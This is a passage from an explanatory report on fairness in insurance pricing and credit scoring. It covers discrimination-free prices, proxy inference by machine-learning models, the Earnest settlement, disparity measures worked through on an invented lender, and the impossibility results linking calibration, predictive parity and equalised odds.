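| Discrimination-free | 450 | 350 | 370 | 430 |

Group B still pays 60 more on average because more of its members live in the more expensive postcode. A price can therefore be free of proxy effects and still fail common tests of fairness between groups, as *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) points out. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes proxy discrimination from differences in groups' average prices.

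To use the formula, the insurer needs data on the protected attribute so it can estimate how costs differ between groups with the same permitted inputs. It does not need to know a new customer's group, because the price doesn't depend on it. The European Union bans sex-based insurance prices, and Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) note in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* that many insurers there have responded by not collecting customers' sex. Without that data, they can't calculate the discrimination-free price.

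### When the premiums do not cover the claims

In the postcode example, all three pricing rules bring in an average of 400 per customer, which covers the claims. This is not always so. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example in which 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. The claims per person are:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
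| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 |

With sex deleted, smokers appear to make 30% more claims than non-smokers. Much of this difference is because most smokers in the example are women, who make more claims whether or not they smoke. Women are 45% of customers, and using that share in the formula gives 0.200 claims for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers, a difference of about 9%.

These rates predict about 110.8 claims in total, but the customers made 112, so premiums based on these rates would fall about 1% short. This happens because being a woman raises claims more among smokers than among non-smokers, and women are overrepresented among smokers. The insurer can correct the shortfall by adjusting the prices or the weights. Here, a weight of about 48% for women would make the totals match. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) allows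 weights other than the population shares for reasons such as this.

Competition is a harder problem, because it pushes insurers to price by risk. Customers in postcode 1 cost 480 on average but pay a discrimination-free price of 450, while those in postcode 2 cost 320 and pay 350. A rival that just leaves group membership out of its model could win the postcode 2 customers by charging 320. Insurers could keep using the discrimination-free formula much more easily if a regulator required it of all of them. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge such market effects but don't analyze them.

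They also do not claim that their definition matches the law in any country. As they describe European law, indirect discrimination requires both that a protected attribute can be inferred and that the protected group is systematically disadvantaged. The formula prevents the inference even when there is no such disadvantage, so the law may not always require the adjustment.

### Later versions of the formula

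The basic calculation predates its name. Lindholm and colleagues credit Pope and Sydnor with essentially the same procedure in 2011, though without the mathematical justification or a correction for shortfalls. Later work has mostly dealt with missing data on the protected attribute and with what should count as that attribute's influence.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, address insurers' lack of data on customers' race or sex by having a trusted third party hold those records, some of them changed at random to protect privacy. The insurer sends the third party its claims data and a transformed version of the permitted inputs. The third party fits the model and returns the prices, so the insurer never sees any customer's race or sex.

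Random errors can be corrected if their rate is known. Suppose a postcode has equal numbers of people from groups A and B, with true average costs of 400 and 500, and the third party's records give the wrong group for 20% of people. People recorded as group A will cost 420 on average and those recorded as group B 480, so the errors shrink the difference from 100 to 60. Anyone who knows the error rate can calculate that the recorded difference is 60% of the true one and recover the original costs. Zhang and colleagues also provide a method for when the error rate is unknown, and examine how a wrong assumption about it affects the prices.

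Whether to remove every influence of a protected attribute is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Araiza Iturria and colleagues that separates the causal routes by which an attribute affects a price. A regulator might, for example, let insurers charge men more because they drive more miles, but not because of a link between sex and occupation. To apply this approach, someone has to decide which routes are acceptable and know enough about the causes to tell the routes apart.

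In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) seek a price that does not respond to small changes in the protected attribute. Their method changes the probabilities used for pricing as little as possible, while keeping the expected loss the same for people with the same permitted inputs. In the postcode example, a price equal to the expected cost would therefore stay at 480 and 320. The method can change prices when an insurer prices on more than the average loss, for instance by giving extra weight to very large losses. With several protected attributes, there may be no set of probabilities that satisfies all the conditions. In that case, they solve the problem for each attribute separately and combine the answers into a compromise.

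### Do more flexible models infer race?

Flexible machine-learning models can use patterns that a linear model misses, including patterns in group membership. Suppose that 2% of group A and 4% of group B default, whatever their income. Divide people into three equally large income bands, with group B making up half of the low band, a tenth of the middle band and half of the high band. Income and group membership are then uncorrelated, so a linear model using only income predicts the same 2.7% risk for everyone. A flexible model using only income predicts 3% for the low and high bands and 2.2% for the middle band, so its predictions partly reflect the difference between the groups.

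A flexible model can also produce different results by race without inferring race. If risk really rises steeply at very low credit scores, a model that captures the curve will raise the predicted risk of people with those scores, who may be more common in some groups. Boonen and colleagues found that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, predicted insurance claims more accurately than a traditional model but widened fairness disparities. That result alone does not show which mechanism was responsible.

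Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tried to separate the two using 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They compared an older and a newer kind of model for predicting whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. The older was a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with income, credit score and the ratio of loan to home value divided into bands. The newer was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted both to 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The random forest's R², the share of the variation in defaults that a model explains, was about 14% higher.

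If the random forest had improved on the older model mainly by inferring race, giving race to the older model should have produced much of the same improvement. Fuster and colleagues therefore went from the older model without race to a random forest with race, and measured how much of the total gain came from adding race and how much from changing the model. They made the two changes in both orders, because race and the other inputs carry some of the same information.

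| Measure of accuracy | Share of the gain from race when added first | Share of the gain from race when added last |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 8% | 10% |
| Precision (share of predicted defaults that were real) | 31% | 6% |
| R² | 8% | 7% |

When Fuster and colleagues added race first, they also let the effects of other inputs differ by race, and this accounts for most of the 31%. On the other measures, at least 90% of the gain came from flexibility. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from using the permitted inputs better rather than from inferring race.

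The inputs still carry information about race. When Fuster and colleagues used them to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, the random forest had an AUC of 0.753, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but the older model's AUC was already 0.749. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the random forest gained little from inferring race better than the older model did. It does not measure how much of the effect of race was already in both models' predictions. The inputs included the borrower's state but no finer location, so a lender with full addresses could probably infer race more accurately.

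A small effect on accuracy can also come with a noticeable effect on prices. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders charge each borrower just enough to break even. This table shows interest rates in percentage points above or below the market average.

| Group | Approved, older model | Approved, random forest | Relative interest rate, older model | Relative interest rate, random forest |
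|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The random forest raised approval rates for every group, most of all for Black borrowers. But it widened the difference in average interest rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. Interest rates also became more spread out within every group, particularly among Black borrowers. The simulation relies on loans that lenders had made, and on an adjustment for higher interest rates making default more likely.

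### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that concerned, among other things, a possible proxy for race called the Cohort Default Rate (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). This US Department of Education figure is the average rate at which a college's borrowers default on their loans.

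Earnest used the rate in its model for refinancing student loans until 13 September 2017, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with the company. Applicants received a subscore based on their college, which counted towards their total score, and those with higher totals got better interest rates. Two applicants with the same income and repayment record could therefore get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid.

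The attorney general alleged that the variable led to a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, but agreed to settle. There was no trial, so no court decided whether the variable had led to discrimination.

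The agreement gives no approval rates or interest rates by race, so the size of the alleged disparity is unknown. It also does not report how well a college's default rate predicted whether an applicant would default once Earnest had accounted for the applicant's own finances. If Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, using that rate would lower their scores on average, whether it mostly stood in for race or, like diabetes in health insurance, carried separate information about risk.

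According to the attorney general, people chose this variable and the others in Earnest's refinancing scorecard, along with their weights, on the theory that they would predict default. The omitted-variable result therefore does not explain this variable's weight either. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions made under the scorecard. If so, the hand-chosen proxy could have influenced the later model through its labels.

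Earnest agreed not to use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models, and to test its lending models every year. The $2.5 million settlement also covered other allegations, including that Earnest had automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection.

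## Measures of disparity, worked through on one lender

Machine learning researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair model but have not agreed on which to prefer, as Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) note in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*. Most compare a single number between groups. They differ mainly in whom they include, such as all applicants, only those who would repay, or only those the lender approved.

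In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 800 would repay a loan, and in group B, 600 would, so the base rates are 80% and 60%. In both groups, the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, rejected | 80 | 60 |
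| Would default, approved | 60 | 120 |
| Would default, rejected | 140 | 280 |
| All approved | 780 | 660 |

### Approval rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the lender approves, which is 78% for group A and 66% for group B. There are two common ways to compare them:

selection-rate difference = 78% − 66% = 12 percentage points

adverse impact ratio = 66% / 78% = 0.846

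A model with equal selection rates across groups meets a standard called statistical parity. Anyone who knows the decisions and each applicant's group can check this without waiting to see who repays.

The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions. If an employer selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is only 0.5, but the difference is one percentage point. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks close to parity, but the lender rejects the second group at five times the rate of the first (10% against 2%).

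The gap arises here because fewer people in group B would repay, which neither number shows. To equalise the rates, the lender could approve 120 of the 340 people it rejected from group B. If it chose them at random, about 21 would repay and 99 would default. The lender could choose better with a more detailed score, but Hurlin and colleagues warn that a default is likely to harm a borrower far more than a rejection.

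### Whether the gap could be chance

A chi-squared test compares the actual numbers with those expected if group made no difference. The lender approved 72% of all applicants, so the expected numbers in each group are 720 approvals and 280 rejections. Every actual number is 60 away from the expected one:

chi-squared = sum of (actual − expected)² / expected

= 60²/720 + 60²/720 + 60²/280 + 60²/280 = 35.7

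Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It produces a value of 35.7 or more about twice in a billion times.

The result depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 50 people in each group and the same approval rates, the lender would approve 39 and 33. The test statistic would be 1.8, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

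Hurlin and colleagues extend this test to other measures. To test equalised odds, for example, they make the comparison separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted, then add the results.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted them in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Guidelines concern employment, but lenders also use the adverse impact ratio. The invented lender passes because its ratio of 0.846 is above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

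The four-fifths rule works badly in small samples. Suppose an employer considers ten people from each of two groups, and each person has a 50% chance of selection. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one will still fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time. One decision can also change the result. Selecting five people from one group and three from the other gives a ratio of 0.6, which fails, but selecting one more person from the second group raises it to 0.8, which passes.

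In very large samples, a gap can pass the rule even though it is certainly not due to chance and affects many people. If the invented lender had a million applicants in each group, its ratio would still be 0.846, but group B would receive 120,000 fewer approvals. Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because they can flag very small gaps when samples are large. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.98.

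Under the Guidelines, agencies can treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Black and colleagues found in interviews that lenders also consider both kinds of significance in their disparate impact tests.

The US government is now withdrawing the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, also quotes the opinion's conclusion that the Guidelines' requirements for justifying a selection procedure "radically deviate" from Title VII's. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the opinion when it removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations,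 effective 31 July.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the rescission of its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. Title VII's rules on disparate impact would remain in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce them.

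The Guidelines also require employers to keep records by race, sex and ethnicity, which are needed to calculate the ratio. The commission's plan to end this requirement was still a proposal in July 2026. In June, a White House office extended its approval of the requirements to 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association.

### Applicants with the same outcome

Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group:

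group A: 720 / 800 = 90%

group B: 540 / 600 = 90%

Equalised odds requires this and also equal approval rates among people who would default:

group A: 60 / 200 = 30%

group B: 120 / 400 = 30%

The invented lender meets both standards. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed them and shows how to adjust an existing model to meet them, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. A US lender that set cut-offs by race or sex would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

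These measures allow approval rates to differ when base rates do. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes equal opportunity as an equal chance of approval for all creditworthy applicants. Hurlin and colleagues cite work by Kozodoi and colleagues that recommends equalised odds for credit scoring, because wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly rejecting one have different costs.

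The lender must know which applicants would have repaid, including those it rejected, but this information is usually missing, as Atif and Giudici (2026) point out in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*. The invented lender's repayment records would not include the 80 creditworthy people it rejected from group A.

A biased label can also make a discriminatory model look fair. Suppose a model reproduced every decision of the managers in the earlier example, who shortlisted 30% of the men and 20% of the equally able women. Among both men and women, it would advance everyone labelled "was shortlisted" and no one else, so it would meet equalised odds exactly, but its adverse impact ratio would be 0.67 (20% divided by 30%).

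### Applicants with the same decision or score

Predictive parity requires the approved members of each group to repay at the same rate:

group A: 720 / 780 = 92.3%

group B: 540 / 660 = 81.8%

The lender fails this test even though it meets equalised odds. It approves 30% of future defaulters in each group, but group B has twice as many of them. When base rates differ, a lender with imperfect predictions generally cannot meet both tests.

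Predictive parity is easier to check than equalised odds because it requires repayment records only for approved borrowers. The lender still has to wait for those borrowers to repay or default.

Calibration applies the same idea to each level of predicted risk. Suppose the lender's model has only two scores, a predicted default risk of 12.5% for everyone it approves and 75% for everyone it rejects. These predictions are correct for the two groups combined:

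| Predicted default risk | Actual risk, group A | Actual risk, group B | Actual risk, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7.7% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 63.6% | 82.4% | 75% |

The scores are not calibrated by group, because they overestimate group A's risk and underestimate group B's at both levels. Hurlin and colleagues note that most machine-learning models tend towards calibration if group membership can be accurately inferred from their inputs. If that were possible here, the model could predict 7.7% for approved people in group A and 18.2% for those in group B. Every prediction would then be correct on average, but two people who otherwise looked alike could get different scores because of their group. Hurlin and colleagues therefore do not consider calibration a strict test of fairness.

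### Applicants with the same legitimate factors

Conditional parity compares applicants who are alike in factors that the analyst considers legitimate, such as income or credit history. Suppose the lender's 2,000 applicants divide by income as follows:

| | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 700 | 630 | 400 | 360 |
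| Lower income | 300 | 150 | 600 | 300 |

In both groups, the lender approves 90% of higher-income applicants and 50% of lower-income ones. The entire 12-point gap in approval rates arises because a smaller share of group B's applicants have higher incomes.

The main dispute is over which factors count as legitimate. An analyst who compared only people living in the same district would not detect redlining between districts. If the analyst held every input constant, any gap would disappear, even if some inputs were strong proxies for race, because a model that does not use group membership makes the same decision for two people with identical inputs.

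Hurlin and colleagues suggest using only the factors with the largest known effect on creditworthiness, or using a clustering algorithm to sort applicants into classes of similar risk. They also warn that conditional parity can disadvantage the group it is meant to protect. For example, women may have fewer serious accidents than men with the same driving history but pay the same car insurance premium.

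### Scores, rankings and prices

Selection rates, equalised odds and predictive parity suit yes-or-no decisions. To apply them to a score, the analyst must first choose a cut-off, and the same scores can look more or less fair at a different one. Atif and Giudici point out that such a test therefore evaluates a model together with a lender's policy.

The earlier example of thin files shows how much the cut-off can affect the adverse impact ratio. With the high cut-off, the ratio was 0.60, and group B, whose scores were less reliable, had the lower approval rate. With the low cut-off, the ratio was 0.94, and group A had the lower rate.

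The standardised mean difference requires no cut-off:

standardised mean difference = (average for one group − average for the other) / standard deviation

In the two-score example, the average predicted default risk is 26.25% in group A and 33.75% in group B. The standard deviation is about 28 percentage points, so the standardised difference is 7.5 / 28, or about 0.27. Dividing by the standard deviation makes models with different score scales comparable.

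Groups with the same average score can differ elsewhere in the distribution. In the thin-file example, both groups have the same average predicted quality, so the standardised mean difference is zero, but their approval rates differ. For a ranking, such as a list of job candidates, it therefore helps to calculate selection rates at several plausible cut-offs too. An analyst who knows the outcomes can also compare the two groups' average scores separately for people who would repay and people who would default, a test that Samad and colleagues call class balance. The invented lender passes because, in both groups, the average predicted risk is 18.75% for people who would repay and 56.25% for people who would default.

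Atif and Giudici measure how far each person's predicted probability was from the actual outcome and compare the ranked errors between groups. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the gap. They tried the method on mortgage applications with four kinds of model, and all four had significantly unequal errors. But US mortgage disclosure records cover lenders' decisions, not later repayment, so the errors are differences from past decisions, which may have been biased.

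For prices, an analyst can compare group averages, calculate the standardised mean difference, or compare customers who match on legitimate factors. None of these measures shows whether each group's prices match its costs. In the earlier home insurance example, when the insurer priced on postcode alone, group B paid more on average than group A but less than its claims cost the insurer.

All of the measures require each person's group, which many lenders do not record. The other requirements differ:

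| Measure | Other data needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference and adverse impact ratio | Decisions | Yes-or-no decisions, or a ranking at several cut-offs |
| Equal opportunity | Decisions, and which applicants would succeed | Yes-or-no decisions |
| Equalised odds | Decisions, and outcomes for all applicants, including those rejected | Yes-or-no decisions |
| Predictive parity | Outcomes for approved applicants | Yes-or-no decisions |
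| Calibration | Predictions and outcomes at each level of risk | Risk scores, and prices based on predicted cost |
| Standardised mean difference | Scores or prices | Rankings and prices |
| Conditional parity | Decisions, scores or prices, and the legitimate factors | All three |

### Tests on German loans

Hurlin and colleagues tried their tests on 1,000 German consumer loans in a study whose final version was published in *Management Science* in January 2026. About 28% of the 690 men and 35% of the 310 women defaulted. The researchers fitted six kinds of model, first with gender as an input and then without it.

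Most combinations of model and measure failed at the 5% level when gender was included, but most models passed without it. One exception was a neural network, whose approval rates still differed significantly between men and women, even among borrowers with similar characteristics.

With only 310 women in the sample, a pass is weak evidence that a model is fair. If a model approved about 75% of applicants, a 5-point gap between men's and women's approval rates would not be statistically significant. A model can also pass several tests on a sample even when the conditions they test could not all hold exactly in the wider population. Hurlin and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same loans, although they repeated the exercise on a larger dataset with separate samples for fitting and testing.

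Small technical choices could change the result. A decision tree that did not use gender as an input classified 81.5% of borrowers correctly and passed the tests. The researchers then slightly changed the range of settings that control the tree's size, and the new tree was 79% accurate but failed on almost every measure. Of the 891 combinations of settings they tried next, 33 produced a tree that had reasonable accuracy, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92, but failed the test of equal approval rates. Such trees were uncommon, but a lender following normal practice could have built one.

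To find out which inputs were responsible, Hurlin and colleagues gave every applicant the same value for one input, left the model otherwise unchanged and repeated the test. Fixing any one of six inputs this way could make the gap in approval rates statistically insignificant: the length of the loan, its purpose, credit history, savings, the status of the applicant's bank account and whether the applicant had a telephone. The telephone variable was only weakly related to gender and to default, so someone checking each input's correlations could easily have missed it.

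Treating everyone as having no telephone barely reduced the tree's AUC, from 0.839 to 0.833. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, rose from 2% to 52%. Deleting an input and refitting the tree worked less well. Without credit history, the refitted tree still failed the test of equal approval rates, probably because related inputs took its place. Deleting bank account status cut the AUC to 0.673.

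A p-value of 52% does not prove that the remaining gap is zero. The researchers also tried many changes on the same loans they used for the test, so one was more likely to pass by luck. A lender would need to check the adjusted model on new applicants.

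## Why the measures conflict

The invented lender meets equalised odds but fails predictive parity, because approved borrowers repay at a rate of 92.3% in group A and 81.8% in group B. The lender could try to close this gap by being stricter with group B while still approving 540 of the 600 people there who would repay. For those 540 to make up 92.3% of its loans to group B, it could make only 585 loans, so it could approve just 45 of the 400 people who would default.

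| | Group A | Group B, original rule | Group B, predictive parity | Group B, equal approval rates (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 | 540 | 600 |
| Would default, approved | 60 | 120 | 45 | 180 |
| All approved | 780 | 660 | 585 | 780 |
| Repayment among approved | 92.3% | 81.8% | 92.3% | 76.9% |
| Approval rate of would-be defaulters | 30% | 30% | 11.25% | 45% |
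| Adverse impact ratio | – | 0.846 | 0.75 | 1 |

The stricter rule achieves predictive parity but violates equalised odds, because an applicant who would default has a 30% chance of approval in group A and an 11.25% chance in group B. It also lowers the adverse impact ratio to 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Equal approval rates would require the lender to make 780 loans to group B, where only 600 people would repay. At least 180 of those loans would end in default, even if the lender could identify everyone who would repay.

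The lender could instead reach predictive parity by loosening its standard for group A. It would have to approve 160 of the 200 applicants in that group who would default, or 80%, to lower the repayment rate among the group's approved applicants to 81.8%. The adverse impact ratio would again be 0.75 (660 / 880).

### The identity behind the conflict

These results follow from an identity that Chouldechova (2017) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In lending terms, let p be the share of a group that would repay, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved borrowers who repay. The true approval rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and the false approval rate is the same for would-be defaulters. In a group of n people,

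approved and repay = n × p × true approval rate

approved and default = n × (1 − p) × false approval rate

Dividing the second line by the first gives the number of defaults per repaid loan, which is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranging,

false approval rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true approval rate

For group A, the false approval rate is 4 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 0.30. For group B, with the same PPV and true approval rate, it is 1.5 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 0.1125. The false approval rates must differ because p differs and the other terms are the same. They would be equal only if the groups had equal base rates or if the lender approved nobody who would default, which would make both rates zero.

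The same quantities determine the adverse impact ratio, which was 0.75 both times. A group's approval rate equals p × true approval rate / PPV, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same true approval rate and PPV, the ratio of their approval rates equals the ratio of their base rates, here 60% / 80%, or 0.75. A lender that meets both equal opportunity and predictive parity will therefore fail the four-fifths rule whenever one group's base rate is less than four-fifths of the other's.

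Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that people rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score with predictive parity could not also have had equal error rates.

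A developer can still choose which measure to give up, but the consequences may be serious. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the rates at which COMPAS wrongly rated people high risk, while keeping predictive parity, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

### The same conflict in scores

A lender might hope to escape the conflict by using a detailed score instead of a yes-or-no decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions:

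- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than addition. If a score is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people who would default. Let u be the average predicted risk of would-be defaulters and v that of would-be repayers. The second and third conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups, so for the invented lender,

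group A: 200u + 800v = 200

group B: 400u + 600v = 400

The first equation gives v = 0.25 × (1 − u), and the second gives v = 0.67 × (1 − u). Both can hold only if u is 1 and v is 0, so the score must give every defaulter a risk of 100% and everyone else a risk of zero. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many values of u and v would satisfy them.

The lender's two-score model shows the trade-off. It gave people who would repay the same average predicted risk in both groups, 18.75%, but its scores were not calibrated by group. Correcting them to match each group's actual risk gives these averages:

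| Average predicted risk after correction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 13.3% | 24.6% |
| People who would default | 46.9% | 63.1% |

Every prediction is now right on average, but a reliable borrower from group B looks almost twice as risky as one from group A.

The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including human judgement, and telling the model which group each person belongs to does not remove the conflict. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, for example by being the same for everybody, but a useful score may still fail to meet them all. In the thin-file example, the two groups were equally good risks on average, but the scores separated good and bad risks much better in group A.

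When groups have different base rates, calibrated scores also cannot have the same average in each group. The invented lender's calibrated scores must average 20% in group A and 40% in group B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a more general version of the identity, showing which combinations of unfairness remain possible whatever adjustment a firm makes.

### Whether small tolerances remove the conflict

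Both results concern exact equality, which regulators and firms rarely require. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but this does not establish how close is close enough.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit on the total of the violations, which is the gap between the groups in average miscalibration plus a weighted average of the two gaps in class balance. This total must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error in either group. With the corrected scores, the average distance between the predicted risk and the actual outcome (0 or 1) is about 0.30 in group B. The base rates differ by 0.20, so the violations must total at least 0.06. A score with that error could not keep every gap within 2 percentage points, because the total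 would then be at most 0.04.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that wider tolerances remove much of the conflict in practice. They began with a version of the problem that uses accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, in place of PPV. If the two error rates and the accuracy may each differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that comply is

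4γ / d − 4γ² / d²

With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, the formula gives 75%. The invented lender complies because its error rates are equal and its accuracy differs by only 4 points, at 86% for group A and 82% for group B. But the formula counts every pair of error rates equally, including those of models no better than a coin toss, so the 75% is not a lender's chance of finding a good model.

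The conflict is harder to avoid with PPV. Bell and colleagues used a computer to count the compliant combinations on a grid of possible values. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many compliant combinations for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points and sometimes 20. They were most common when base rates were near 50%.

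The invented lender could meet 5-point tolerances if it still approved 90% of would-be repayers in both groups but only 20% of would-be defaulters in group A and 15% in group B. Repayment among approved borrowers would then be 94.7% in group A and 90.0% in group B. The lender would need a better model to do this. Its adverse impact ratio would be 0.79, still just below four-fifths, because the tolerances do not cover approval rates.

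If group A's approvals stayed as they are, a tolerance of 5 points would not resolve the conflict. Even if the lender approved 95% of group B's would-be repayers and only 25% of its would-be defaulters, the repayment rate among approved group B applicants would be 85.1%, about 7 points below group A's.

Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, they looked for a list of people that met all three tolerances even with 30% of its entries being errors. They succeeded in 29 of the 32 cases. In data on 30,000 Taiwanese borrowers, where 20.9% of women and 24.2% of men defaulted, they found such a list at every length they tried. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban students.

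These experiments show that compliant lists exist, but the computer chose each list using everyone's true outcome, which a lender cannot know in advance. Bell and colleagues reason that if such a list exists, so does a model that would select it, but they leave open how to find that model without knowing the outcomes. They also prove that dividing people further, for example by race and sex together, never narrows the widest gap in base rates and usually widens it. The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are close and predictions are good, but it remains serious for a lender with a 20-point gap in base rates and a mediocre model.

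### Choosing by who bears the error

If a firm cannot meet every measure, someone has to choose which ones it should meet. Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that this choice is a moral commitment. They also point out that auditors who test one criterion while aiming at another can reach conflicting verdicts, as they would on the invented lender.

One approach is to ask whom each kind of mistake harms. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the average extra penalty for harmless people in one group is the difference in penalties multiplied by the gap in error rates between the groups. The same calculation applies to loans. If a loan is worth 1,000 to a reliable borrower, and a lender approves 90% of reliable borrowers in one group and 80% in another, reliable borrowers in the second group are on average 100 worse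 off than those in the first. This is an argument for equal opportunity in lending and hiring, where the person wrongly turned away suffers most of the harm.

It is harder to say whom a wrong approval harms. The lender loses money, but the borrower also faces fees, penalties and a damaged credit record. Under the predictive parity rule, the lender refuses group B's would-be defaulters more often than group A's, and it is debatable whether this harms or protects them. Someone who thought it protected them could accept the rule, since it also satisfies equal opportunity, but would have to defend an adverse impact ratio of 0.75.

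Error rates can also change when new people apply, even if every decision about earlier applicants stays the same. Suppose 200 more people from group B apply to the invented lender, all obviously unable to repay, and it rejects them all. Group B's false approval rate falls from 30% to 20% (120 / 600), so the lender no longer meets equalised odds.

A firm can even equalise error rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, tried this with a model they fitted to the COMPAS data. They gradually blurred the predictions for Black defendants by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, equal shares of Black and white people scored above the cut-off only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the Black defendants above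 the cut-off were no longer the riskiest ones.

Choosing a single measure does not eliminate disparities. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that models trained to minimise error can perform unequally when data are limited or outcomes are partly unpredictable, even if the models are not required to meet incompatible measures.

### One risk cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Suppose the invented lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default. A loan is worth making if the risk of default is below

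gain / (gain + loss) = 100 / (100 + 400) = 20%

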